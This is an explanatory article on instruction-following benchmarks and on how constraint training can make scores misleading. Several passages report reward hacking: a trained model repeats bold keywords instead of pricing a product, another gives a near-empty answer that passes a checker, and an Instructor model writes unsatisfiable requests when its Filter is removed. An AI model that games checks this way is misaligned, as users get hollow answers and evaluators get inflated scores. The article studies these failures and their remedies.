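The useless second answer gets the same reward as the good first one. The model also learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers get the same reward, because the formula then makes every advantage zero. The constraints must therefore be hard enough that some answers fail, but not all of them.

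### What the practice changed

Pyatkin and colleagues started from Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with Ai2's OLMo 2. Some had already been trained for chat. The others were base models, which had only been pretrained, and the researchers trained these to write out their reasoning before answering. The base models have no scores from before this training because they lacked the chat format that the tests require.

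| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (a chat version of Llama 3.1) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2, chat version | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

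Training clearly helped with constraint types the models had never practised. Tülu 3's success on IFBench's word constraints, for instance, rose from 7 to 48 per cent. But the two tests rank the trained models differently. Tülu 3 finished 4 points ahead of the Llama base model on IFEval and almost 10 points behind it on IFBench, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama. Choosing between them on IFEval scores alone would therefore favour the model that handles new constraints less well.

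Models trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints did better on both IFEval and IFBench than models trained with up to three, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two.

The researchers trained models on all 29 IFTrain constraint types and added 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the highest IFEval score, while the number of IFEval types had less effect on the IFBench score.

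Even within one constraint type, the numbers in the training prompts mattered. In one experiment, models were trained on limits such as "at most N sentences" with N between 20 and 40, then tested with N between 1 and 20. They did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. Leaving out a whole category of constraints did the most harm when the category was length or keywords, while leaving out letter case or format barely changed the IFEval score.

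The training method also made a much bigger difference on IFEval, which tests familiar types of instruction, than on IFBench, which tests new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts and checkers to compare GRPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of one better and one worse answer. Starting from the same Tülu 3 model, GRPO reached 89.7 per cent on IFEval and DPO reached 79.7. On IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 300 prompts.

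### The damage to answers, and two remedies

**Reward hacking** means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as the three-word answer about bread does. In a real case from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its price to maximise its profit. It also required at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", at least six highlighted sections, and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The trained model wrote those five words in bold over and over, and didn't work out a price.

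To measure the training's general effect, the researchers removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer handled the rest of the prompt. It rated the answers from before the training higher on both IFEval and IFBench. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to general requests, Tülu 3's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its school mathematics score fell by only about one point and its general knowledge score by about two, so the training had mostly harmed how the model answered rather than its knowledge.

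Their remedy adds the verdict of a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one constraint worth 1 point, a good answer that meets it now scores 2, and a string of keywords that meets it scores 0.5. An answer that misses the constraint still scores 0, however well written, so it ranks below the keywords.

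After 1,100 training steps with this reward, AlpacaEval 2 was back up to 31.6 and IFEval stood at 86.1. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend combining the two signals, but IFBench reached only 30, compared with 44.6 without the reward model and about 25 at the start, so roughly three-quarters of the gain on new constraint types was lost. Some of that loss may be due to other settings, since this run sampled eight answers per prompt instead of 16.

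In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) also found this problem in publicly released models, which met more constraints after this kind of training but gave worse answers. Their method, CALIF, needs no reward model. It shows the request, without the constraints, to a frozen copy of the model from before the training and measures how likely that copy would be to produce the answer. More likely answers receive a bonus. A string of bold keywords is an unlikely reply to a question about profit, so it should receive little.

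CALIF improved IFBench scores in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while answer quality stayed near or above its earlier level. On three benchmarks graded with rubrics, the trained models beat their starting points in 40 of 45 comparisons. These results are better evidence than another IFBench score because the training never used those rubrics. Still, a likelihood bonus rewards probable answers, so it could discourage a model from writing the unusual text that some constraints require.

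### Training on instructions the model writes itself

A fixed list of constraint types stops being useful for training once the model meets nearly all of them, because answers that all pass produce no advantage. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep the practice difficult without human annotators or a stronger model. One copy of the model, the Instructor, learns to write harder instructions, and another, the Follower, learns to carry them out. A frozen copy of the latest Follower, the Filter, rejects contradictory or invalid instructions, and a second frozen copy, the Judger, decides which constraints an answer meets.

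If A is the share of constraints that the Judger considers met, the rewards are

Follower's reward = A
Instructor's reward = 1 − A if the Filter accepts the instruction, otherwise 0

When the Follower meets three of five constraints, it earns 0.6 and the Instructor earns 0.4, so the Instructor earns more by finding requests that the Follower still fails. Training started from 5,120 ordinary instructions and alternated between the two for three rounds. As training went on, simple constraints on sentences and paragraphs became less common, while constraints on formatting, roles and audiences became more common.

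SEIF uses a model for grading, so it can train on constraints that no short program can check. All five models in the study improved on IFEval, by 2.2 to 5.1 points. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B also improved on the other five instruction-following benchmarks, with gains ranging from 2.9 points on multilingual conversations to 6.6 on writing tasks. Scores for science, reasoning and mathematics barely changed on average. SEIF's IFEval gains are smaller than those Pyatkin and colleagues obtained, but its improvements are spread much more evenly across benchmarks.

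The Filter turned out to be essential, because without it the Instructor can earn its reward by writing requests that nobody could satisfy. Training without the Filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's IFEval score by 1.5 points, so anyone tracking only IFEval would have thought the training had worked. But the model's score fell by 2 points on CFBench, another test of constraints, and slightly on FollowBench.

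The Judger agreed with human annotators only about 73 per cent of the time, and the Filter about 80 per cent. That was enough for the model to improve, but a Judger made from the model in training probably shares many of its misreadings, and self-generated practice will not correct the ones they share. A fourth and fifth round changed IFEval scores by at most 0.3 points in the three models tested, so the method has not produced continuing improvement.

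### Keeping the best of many versions

Developers can also raise a score after training has finished. Suppose they have 20 versions of a model, all of which would truly score 80 per cent, and test each on a benchmark with a standard error of 2.3 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the luckiest of the 20 will on average land 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

1.87 × 2.3 ≈ 4.3 points

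The developers would publish a score of about 84 per cent for a model no better than the other 19. The overstatement would be 2.7 points with five versions and 5.8 points with 100.

The true effect is smaller because all the versions answer the same prompts, so an easy set of prompts raises all their scores. If r is the correlation between their errors, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − r). It falls to 3.0 points when r is 0.5 and to 1.4 when r is 0.9. Versions saved a few steps apart in one training run give very similar answers, so picking the best of them should inflate the score only slightly. Luck can inflate it more when the versions come from separate runs with different data or settings. The versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real.

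SEIF trained Qwen2.5-7B on six schedules, which varied the number of passes over the data in each round, and compared them on the same benchmarks used for its main results. The chosen schedule produced the headline IFEval score of 78.6, a gain of 4.7 points. The average gain across all six was 3.5 points. Part of the difference may well be a real effect of the schedule, since the schedules gave the model different amounts of early and late training.

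The same comparison illustrates a problem that more prompts would not fix. Two schedules tied at 78.6 on IFEval, one with most of its training in the first round and the other with most in the last. A developer choosing by IFEval alone could have taken either, but the late-heavy schedule did worse on all five other benchmarks, including by 2.3 points on FollowBench. Choosing a model on one benchmark and reporting its score on another keeps lucky selection from inflating the reported score. Choosing on several different benchmarks also reduces the risk of keeping a model with a narrow skill.

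### How small models reach 97 per cent

By October 2026, a model that fits in about a gigabyte of memory had scored 96.7 per cent on IFEval. The table tracks Liquid AI's models since mid-2025, using the company's own figures from *Introducing LFM2*, *Introducing LFM2.5*, the LFM2.5-24B-A2B announcement and *Introducing LFM3* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Released | IFEval, per cent | IFBench, per cent |
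|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B | 1.2 billion | Mid-2025 | 74.9 | 20.7 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct | 1.2 billion | January 2026 | 86.2 | 47.3 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.6 billion | August 2026 | 95.4 | 60.5 |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B | 24 billion, 2 billion active at a time | October 2026 | 96.8 | 74.7 |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | October 2026 | 96.7 | 73.0 |

Size explains little of this rise, since the first two models are equally large and LFM3-1.7B is smaller than the August model. Training changed much more. Liquid AI pretrained LFM2.5 on far more text and used large-scale reinforcement learning in several stages. For the 24-billion-parameter model, it also gave instruction following extra weight in a late stage of pretraining. It later trained LFM3-1.7B with reinforcement learning on many subjects at once, from mathematics to structured output.

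Other developers' small models have also passed 90 per cent. In Liquid AI's October tests, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B scored 92.5 on IFEval but only 38.2 on IFBench. LFM3-1.7B did far better on both, so its skill extends beyond IFEval's 25 instruction types. However, IFBench's instruction types and checkers have been public since 2025, so a model that scores high there may have been trained on them.

According to the LFM2.5-1.2B-Instruct page on Ollama, a library of models that people can run on their own computers, the model's IFEval figure is an average of the benchmark's four accuracy measures. If the later figures are also averages of all four, they should be compared with GPT-4's average of about 81 per cent, not its 77 per cent.

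The scores a developer reports for rival models can also change. The model card for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* lists Qwen3.5-9B at 56.5 per cent on IFBench and 62.6 on Multi-IF, a test of instructions over several turns. Two months later, Liquid AI's table listed the same model at 48.8 and 84.4. These changes presumably come from different settings, and they are larger than most of the leads developers advertise.

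The SEIF experiments include VERIF-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained specifically to follow instructions. It scored 87.1 on IFEval, only 2 points behind Claude Opus 4.7, one of the leading models of early 2026, but it was about 30 points behind on both CFBench and WritingBench.

### When useful practice becomes training for the test

Training a model on particular types of constraint, such as word limits, makes it more useful to people who set those constraints. Tülu 3's success rate on IFEval's length constraints rose from 69 to 89 per cent. A company whose prompts use only IFEval's 25 constraint types can expect the performance that the score indicates.

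The reply fails when people take the score as evidence about instructions the model has not practised. Practice is useful, rather than training for the test, if the gain carries over to constraint types and tasks outside the training, without making the answers worse.

By that standard, one training run can be both useful practice and training for the test. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, it gained 19 points on IFBench's new constraint types and lost 12 on general requests. The higher IFBench score reflects a real improvement in meeting constraints, but it is misleading as a measure of how well the model does what people ask.

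The distinction is hardest to draw when a developer writes both the test and the training. SaylorTwift, in *Add IFStruct v1.0 evaluation result for LiquidAI/LFM2.5-350M*, recorded a result for one of Liquid AI's smallest models on the company's own benchmark, IFStruct. Reinforcement learning that Liquid AI named after the benchmark raised the score from 21.1 to 44.9. The model may now be much more useful to people who need the kind of output IFStruct tests, but only a test that the training was not built around could show how far the improvement extends.

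## Finding out whether a high score reflects a general skill

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually have to judge a high score by changing the test and checking whether the score holds up. A model with a general skill should cope with new constraint types, different wording and unusual requests. If a model's score falls, the developer may have trained it for the original test, but the score may also have fallen because the changed test is harder.

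### New constraint types

**Held-out constraint types** are those a model was not trained on, so they test whether its skill carries over. IFBench was an early attempt to build a whole benchmark from them. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people who use language models what constraints they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills, and kept the ones that a short program could check. One of the 58 types requires every Nth word to be in French, and another requires twice as many statements as questions.

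The researchers added these constraints to unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Models were therefore unlikely to have seen either the constraints or the requests in training. Annotators checked that the constraint suited the request in all 300 prompts, since a rule about code, for example, would not fit a request for a summary.

In 2025, models scored much lower on IFBench than on IFEval. The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on IFBench. Even leading models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50 per cent on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning they had learned those particular types and not a skill that extends to others.

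### Unfamiliar or harder

The gap alone does not prove this. Pyatkin and colleagues chose the constraints partly to make the benchmark challenging. Keeping a ratio of two statements to every question throughout an answer is harder than leaving out commas, even for a person who has never seen either test. A model that had practised neither set of constraints would probably also do worse on IFBench.

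The way a prompt presents a constraint can also change the score substantially. IFBench has a second version in which the model is given a finished answer and must rewrite it to meet a constraint. After training on single requests only, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 45.9 per cent on the ordinary version and 71.7 per cent on the rewriting version. The constraint types were equally new in both, so novelty cannot explain the 26-point difference. The effect did not hold for every model, as the one trained from the Qwen2.5 base scored slightly lower on the rewriting version.

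To separate difficulty from practice, a tester needs a baseline model that has practised neither set. The original GPT-4 would be a reasonable choice. It scored 77 per cent on IFEval before developers could have trained for that test, so its IFBench score would indicate how much harder the new types are. Suppose it scored 40, while a newer model scored 92 on IFEval and 45 on IFBench:

excess gap = (92 − 45) − (77 − 40) = 10 points

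On these made-up figures, difficulty accounts for 37 points of the newer model's gap, and practice on IFEval's types might account for the other 10.

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare, because a model that already scores 92% has little room to improve. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained an earlier version of Tülu 3 on constraints, it gained 11 points on IFEval and 19 on IFBench. But its odds of success, the ratio of passes to failures, rose by a factor of 2.8 on IFEval and 2.4 on IFBench, so by this measure it improved slightly more on the constraint types it had practised. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

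A developer could avoid the problem by writing a large pool of constraint types, dividing it at random, and training one copy of a model on each half. The developer would then test both copies on the whole pool. Each type would be new to only one copy, so differences in difficulty between types would cancel out. Outsiders can do the same with any model whose weights are public, if they can afford two training runs.

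Some of Ai2's training experiments come close to this, because they compare differently trained models on the same test. For example, models did worse when the numbers in their training constraints came from a different range than those in the test. The test was equally hard for all the models, so this result is better evidence of narrow learning than the gap between IFEval and IFBench.

Another result shows no sign of narrow learning. The last stage of Tülu 3's training included rewards for meeting IFEval's constraint types, yet it raised the IFEval score by only 1.3 points and the IFBench score by 3.4. Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. Models probably did overfit to IFEval in 2025, but we can't tell how much from their IFEval and IFBench scores.

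### Small changes to familiar prompts

A tester can also keep the constraint types and change the prompts. Dong and colleagues first tried this with word limits. They took 48 IFEval prompts and varied the limit from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10, using "at least", "at most" and "around". Small changes made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts that it had passed, for example when "at most 600" became "at most 610". Added difficulty cannot explain those failures, because any answer that fits the first limit also fits the second.

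A language model then wrote variants of all 541 IFEval prompts in three ways. One of the original prompts is for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well.

| Kind of variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Only the phrasing | A "blog-style article" of at least 400 words |
| Distractor | An extra request that does not affect the score | Put a blank line between paragraphs |
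| Reconfiguration | The number or relation in a constraint, or the task | Around 450 words |

GPT-5-mini screened the variants for faults using the code of IFEval's checkers. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately faulty prompts in a trial. The finished benchmark, IFEval++, has 541 groups of ten prompts. Each group contains an original prompt and three variants of each of the three kinds.

The main measure, reliable@k, gives credit for a group only if the model passes all k prompts in it:

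reliable@k = 1 if p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = k, otherwise 0

Here p is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the benchmark's score is the average over all groups. An answer passes a prompt only if it meets every constraint under strict checking.

This measure can differ greatly from average accuracy. Suppose two models each answer ten versions of five prompts.

| Prompt | Versions passed by model A | Versions passed by model B |
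|---|---|---|
| Blog post | 9 | 10 |
| Email | 9 | 10 |
| Summary | 10 | 10 |
| Recipe | 9 | 10 |
| Poem | 9 | 6 |
| **Average accuracy** | **92%** | **92%** |
| **reliable@10** | **20%** | **80%** |

Both models pass 46 of the 50 prompts. Model A can fail on almost any task if the prompt changes a little, while model B has trouble only with the poem. A company that uses one carefully tested prompt may not mind model A's failures, but they matter for a public chatbot, which receives the same request in many forms.

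Dong and colleagues tested 46 models. The table shows four of them, with the score each would get if it had the same chance of passing every prompt and its failures were independent.

| Model | IFEval, per cent | reliable@10, per cent | Relative drop, per cent | If failures were independent, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9 | 43.9 |
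| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6 | 27.9 | 54.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8 | 0.4 |

The drops are less alarming than they look, because a model that sometimes fails will nearly always do worse when it has to pass ten prompts in a row. Weak models therefore tend to have the largest drops, whether or not anyone trained them for IFEval. All four models scored above the figures in the last column because their failures were concentrated in certain groups.

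Repeating the same prompt is a fairer comparison. Llama 3.3 70B passed all ten repeats of an original prompt 85.6 per cent of the time, so repetition alone accounts for 6.5 of the 21.1 points between its IFEval score and its reliable@10. The changes to the prompts account for roughly the rest. The split is approximate because the repeated answers must have involved some randomness, which the researchers turned off for the main test.

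Rewording the prompts accounted for little of the drop. Llama 3.3 70B passed the original and all three rewordings in 88.9 per cent of groups. The figure was 80.0 per cent with distractors and 80.6 per cent with reconfigured prompts. If the model had mainly memorised IFEval's wording, the rewordings should have lowered its score much more.

The other two kinds of variant can make a prompt harder, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. In the blog post example, an answer of 700 words meets "at least 400" but not "around 450". To detect narrow practice, a tester should compare "at least 400" with "at least 410", or include a baseline model, as with new constraint types.

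The measure captures differences that average accuracy misses. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on reliable@10. But developers can train for consistency too. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts, after removing exact copies of the test, and its reliable@10 climbed steadily to above 45 per cent, whereas training on a general set of instructions lowered it slightly. Every variant also uses only IFEval's 25 constraint types, so a model that has practised all of them in many forms could score very well and still fail on a new type.

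### Instructions that go against trained habits

Training gives models habits, such as adding comments to code or presenting advice as a list. *Inverse IFEval* tests whether models can drop such habits on request. Researchers at ByteDance and several Chinese universities built the test by finding regular patterns in the example answers that developers use for training, then reversing them. Experts wrote the first questions, language models produced more, and experts reviewed the results. The test has 506 questions in English and 506 in Chinese.

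Models grade the responses. The researchers chose the judge model and its instructions separately for each category, which raised grading accuracy from 88 to 98 per cent, measured against scores verified by experts.

The table gives the English results from September 2025 for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The Thinking version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

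| Category | Example of the task | Questions | Thinking, per cent | Instruct, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | Notice that none of the options is right | 45 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Put exactly one typo in the first sentence | 43 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 99 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Give ten pieces of advice without a list or separate paragraphs | 41 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
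| Deliberately incorrect answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 93 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Instructional induction | Solve a familiar-looking problem without falling back on the usual method | 77 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | Follow an instruction that changes partway through | 54 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answering | Answer from a premise that contradicts the facts | 54 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
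| **Overall** | | **506** | **54.2** | **40.3** |

OpenAI's o3 came first in both languages, with 75.7 per cent in English and 76.5 in Chinese. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but only fifteenth on this test. The researchers attribute such drops to habits learned in training, and argue that reasoning before answering helps a model overcome them.

The formatting category supports them best. Leaving out bullet points takes no more skill than adding them, and IFEval has a constraint type that requires an exact number of bullets. A model that can produce a list on request but can't avoid one probably just has a habit of writing lists. The category has only 41 questions, so the Instruct version's score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but the two versions are 36 points apart.

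The overall score is harder to interpret. In the example for question correction, two workshops assemble 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the user wants to know how many they can assemble in 20 days. The correct answer, 1,520, is missing from the options, which run from 1,516 to 1,519. A good reply points out the mistake, which requires judgement about what the user needs more than obedience to an instruction. The Thinking version did far worse than the Instruct version on question correction and somewhat worse on two other categories, so reasoning does not help with every kind of habit.

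Some models may score low because their training discourages the requested behaviour, not because they lack the skill. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 71.7 per cent on unusual formatting in English, close to the best result, but only 32.6 per cent on deliberately wrong answers. Developers train models to be accurate, and few users want an instruction to override that training easily. A tester could explain that the wrong answers are for a quiz and see whether the model then complies.

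Ordinary training on polished answers could also make a model use lists habitually, so even a clear failure to drop that habit does not show that a developer trained the model for IFEval. The test is more useful for finding which instructions a model fails to follow than for explaining a high score elsewhere.

### Giving every model the same preparation

If models have prepared for a test to different degrees, a tester can give them all the same training for it before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this nearly erased the lead of newer models in knowledge and mathematics. They liken the method to what happened at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers responded by letting everyone train at altitude.

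Their procedure trains every model on the same practice material, in three passes, before the test. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. To check the method, the researchers deliberately gave copies of older models an unfair advantage by training them on the material for one pass. This put the copies 8.6 points ahead of the originals on MMLU and 22.3 ahead on GSM8K. After further training for both groups, each lead shrank to 0.6 points.

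Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models, and measured how well the benchmarks agreed on the ranking. Their measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = share of model pairs in the same order − share in the opposite order

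The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 76 per cent of model pairs in the same order before the training and 88 per cent after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement therefore seems to have come from uneven preparation.

The training could also have taught the models the skill itself. A model that was bad at arithmetic may have become good at it after training on 600,000 mathematics problems. The equal scores would then not show that the models were equally able to begin with, and the first test would have measured a real difference, although one that was easy to remove with training.

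The choice of practice material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one small mathematics model on four different sets of about 1,000 examples. Its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points across the sets, so a tester's choice of set could accidentally favour some models.

Their alternative trains the model on the benchmark's own questions but uses almost none of the answers. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then answers each of the other questions many times and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. To check that the models were not just learning the test questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, where they did almost equally well.

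On mathematics, specially trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost vanished after this preparation. Different test settings may account for part of the change, since the earlier scores came from other researchers' papers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead, so the method does not make all models equal.

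None of these three studies included an instruction-following benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left out IFEval because their main comparison used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues needed benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and Wang and Heckel tested mathematics and clinical diagnosis. Majority voting would work poorly for instruction following, because a request for an email has no single right answer, but checkers could supply the rewards instead.

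Pyatkin and colleagues came close to such a trial, though for another purpose, when they trained chat models from three families on constraints. The spread between the models' IFBench scores shrank from 14.6 points to 1.3. On IFEval, it barely changed, from 19.4 points to 17.7, mostly because OLMo 2 remained behind the others. Three models are too few for a firm conclusion, but their IFBench ranking before this training was apparently a poor guide to how well they could perform after it.

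A proper trial would also have to measure answer quality, because reinforcement learning on constraints can damage it. The trial could not include most leading commercial models, because their developers do not let outsiders train them freely.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, testing models after equal preparation measures their potential, while an ordinary test measures what they do now. Potential matters to a company choosing a model to train further. The ordinary score is more useful to someone who wants to use a chatbot as it is, provided that the test resembles their requests.

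### Judging a claimed score

Suppose a developer reports 95 per cent on IFEval. A tester should first repeat the test with the developer's settings and accuracy measure, since a difference in either may explain a surprising score. The next checks are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| What the tester does | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the prompts and also repeats the originals | The model passes clearly fewer rewordings | It memorised prompts or their wording |
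| Changes the numbers without making the limits harder | The score falls | It practised a narrow range of numbers |
| Asks for the opposite of a habit, such as prose instead of a list | The model fails, but succeeds once told that this instruction comes first | It has the ability, but habit gets in the way |
| Adds new constraint types and tests a baseline model on them too | The model's score falls much further than the baseline's | It practised the old types |
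| Adds new constraint types and tests a baseline model on them too | Both scores fall by about the same amount | The new types are harder |
| Gives the model and its rivals the same training | The model's lead disappears | It had prepared more for the test |
| Gives the model and its rivals the same training | The model's lead remains | It has an advantage that this practice does not supply |

In Liquid AI's figures from October 2026, the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores was 54 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 24 for LFM3-1.7B. Both models took the same tests, so the difficulty of IFBench can't by itself explain the difference. Qwen3.5-4B may have learned IFEval's constraint types too narrowly, or LFM3-1.7B may have been trained on IFBench's. Testing both models on new constraint types would help to decide between these explanations. If LFM3-1.7B kept most of its 35-point IFBench lead, its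 skill would extend well beyond both benchmarks. If the lead vanished, training on IFBench's types would be the likelier explanation.

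## Scoring the main task together with the constraints

IFEval and IFBench share a weakness that new wording and new constraint types do not remove, because their checkers test only the constraints. Suppose a tenant with no hot water asks how to relight the boiler. The answer must have at most 30 words, use "boiler" exactly twice, contain no commas and finish with "Stay warm." A model replies:

> The boiler is a boiler. Stay warm.

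A clear explanation that used "boiler" three times would fail, but this reply scores 100 per cent.

Leading models sometimes satisfy a constraint while neglecting the request itself. Yoon and colleagues ran several of them on IFBench and had three model judges rate, from 1 to 10, how well each answer dealt with the request. When one prompt required exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker passed it, and the judges gave it 2.00. The model's answer to the same request without the constraint earned 9.33. Models that met more constraints also tended to get lower ratings for quality. Some loss is unavoidable, since a rule such as writing every Nth word in French makes any answer harder to read.

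Even a trivial ban can make a model leave out information. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 40 requests for explanations or advice and banned commas, the word "the" or other common elements. In side-by-side comparisons, model judges rated the constrained answers 14 to 48 per cent less comprehensive, and ten human evaluators found similar losses. In a sample from three of the models, the constrained answers kept only half of the facts in the unconstrained ones. The models obeyed most of the bans more than 90 per cent of the time, so a checker that tested only for compliance would have missed these losses.

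### How LIFT scores a document

To catch such answers, a benchmark has to grade the main task too. Pyatkin and colleagues did this during training with a reward model's overall score. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) at the AI developer AI21 Labs used a more specific method. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, includes the required content of each answer in its list of constraints.

Each task is to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline of headings. In an outlined task, each constraint applies to one section, and the grader checks for it only there. In a sample task on the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section must explain why the championships matter and trace their origins. It must also be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times.

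The topics come from a Wikipedia list of important articles. A program draws a random skeleton of headings, a language model fills it in and proposes constraints, and the program samples from those constraints. Checkers test language, letter case, emojis and word counts. A model judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, rates content, lists, tables and code from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as a pass.

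LIFT-Bench has 784 tasks in ten splits. Four splits of 85 tasks each have short documents with about four sections, and four splits of 66 tasks each have long documents with about nine. The other two splits, with 90 tasks each, have no outline, so every constraint applies to the whole document. Splits of the same kind use the same topics and outlines and differ only in the number of constraints, so harder topics can't explain a lower score on a split with more constraints.

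The score of an outlined task is

score = 0.1 × share of structure checks passed + 0.9 × share of all other constraints met

The structure checks test whether the title matches the outline and whether each section contains at least a paragraph of prose. Tasks without an outline have no structure checks, so their score is the share of constraints met.

The table shows scores for two made-up drafts of the hockey document, one careful and the other filler stuffed with the required words. The requirements for the document's second and third sections are also made up.

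| Requirement | Grader | Careful draft | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline: title, and prose in three sections | Program | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| History: explain why the championships matter | Judge | Pass | Fail |
| History: trace their origins | Judge | Pass | Fail |
| History: use "tournament" at least three times | Program | Fail | Pass |
| History: write in German | Program | Pass | Pass |
| Format: explain how teams qualify | Judge | Pass | Fail |
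| Format: include an emoji | Program | Fail | Pass |
| Records: name the most successful teams | Judge | Pass | Fail |
| Records: write in capitals | Program | Pass | Pass |

Careful draft: 0.1 × 4/4 + 0.9 × 6/8 = 0.775
Filler: 0.1 × 4/4 + 0.9 × 4/8 = 0.55

If only the four program-checked constraints outside the outline counted, the filler would score 100 per cent and the careful draft 50. LIFT's formula gives the careful draft the higher score, but the filler still gets more than half marks. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response without a meaningful document scores close to zero even if it satisfies every formatting constraint. Their formula does not guarantee this, because the 90 per cent they call "content" also covers word counts, letter case and emojis. Multiplying the share of judged requirements met by the share of program-checked ones met would give the filler 0 and the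 careful draft 0.5.

The careful draft lost a point for not using the English word "tournament" three times. This has little to do with obedience, because natural German prose would use "Turnier" instead. LIFT's generator does not check a task's constraints against one another, a limitation Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge.

### Section-level and document-wide constraints

Goldstein and colleagues tested 17 models, with eight answers per task. The table gives the average scores of the nine in their main comparison.

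| Model | Section-level constraints | Document-wide constraints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 falls from first place to fifth when the constraints apply to the whole document, and Qwen3.8 rises from seventh to third. Their exact ranks are unreliable because the models ranked third to sixth on these tasks are within 0.02 of one another, and each average has a margin of error of about 0.03. But Kimi K3's lead of 0.13 over GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

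The fall is surprising because the document-wide tasks have far fewer constraints. When the researchers compared only tasks with ten constraints or fewer, every model but Qwen3.8 still did significantly worse on the document-wide ones. The easy marks for structure explain little of the fall. If document-wide tasks also gave a tenth of the score for structure, and GPT-5.5 earned all of it, its score would rise only from 0.71 to 0.74.

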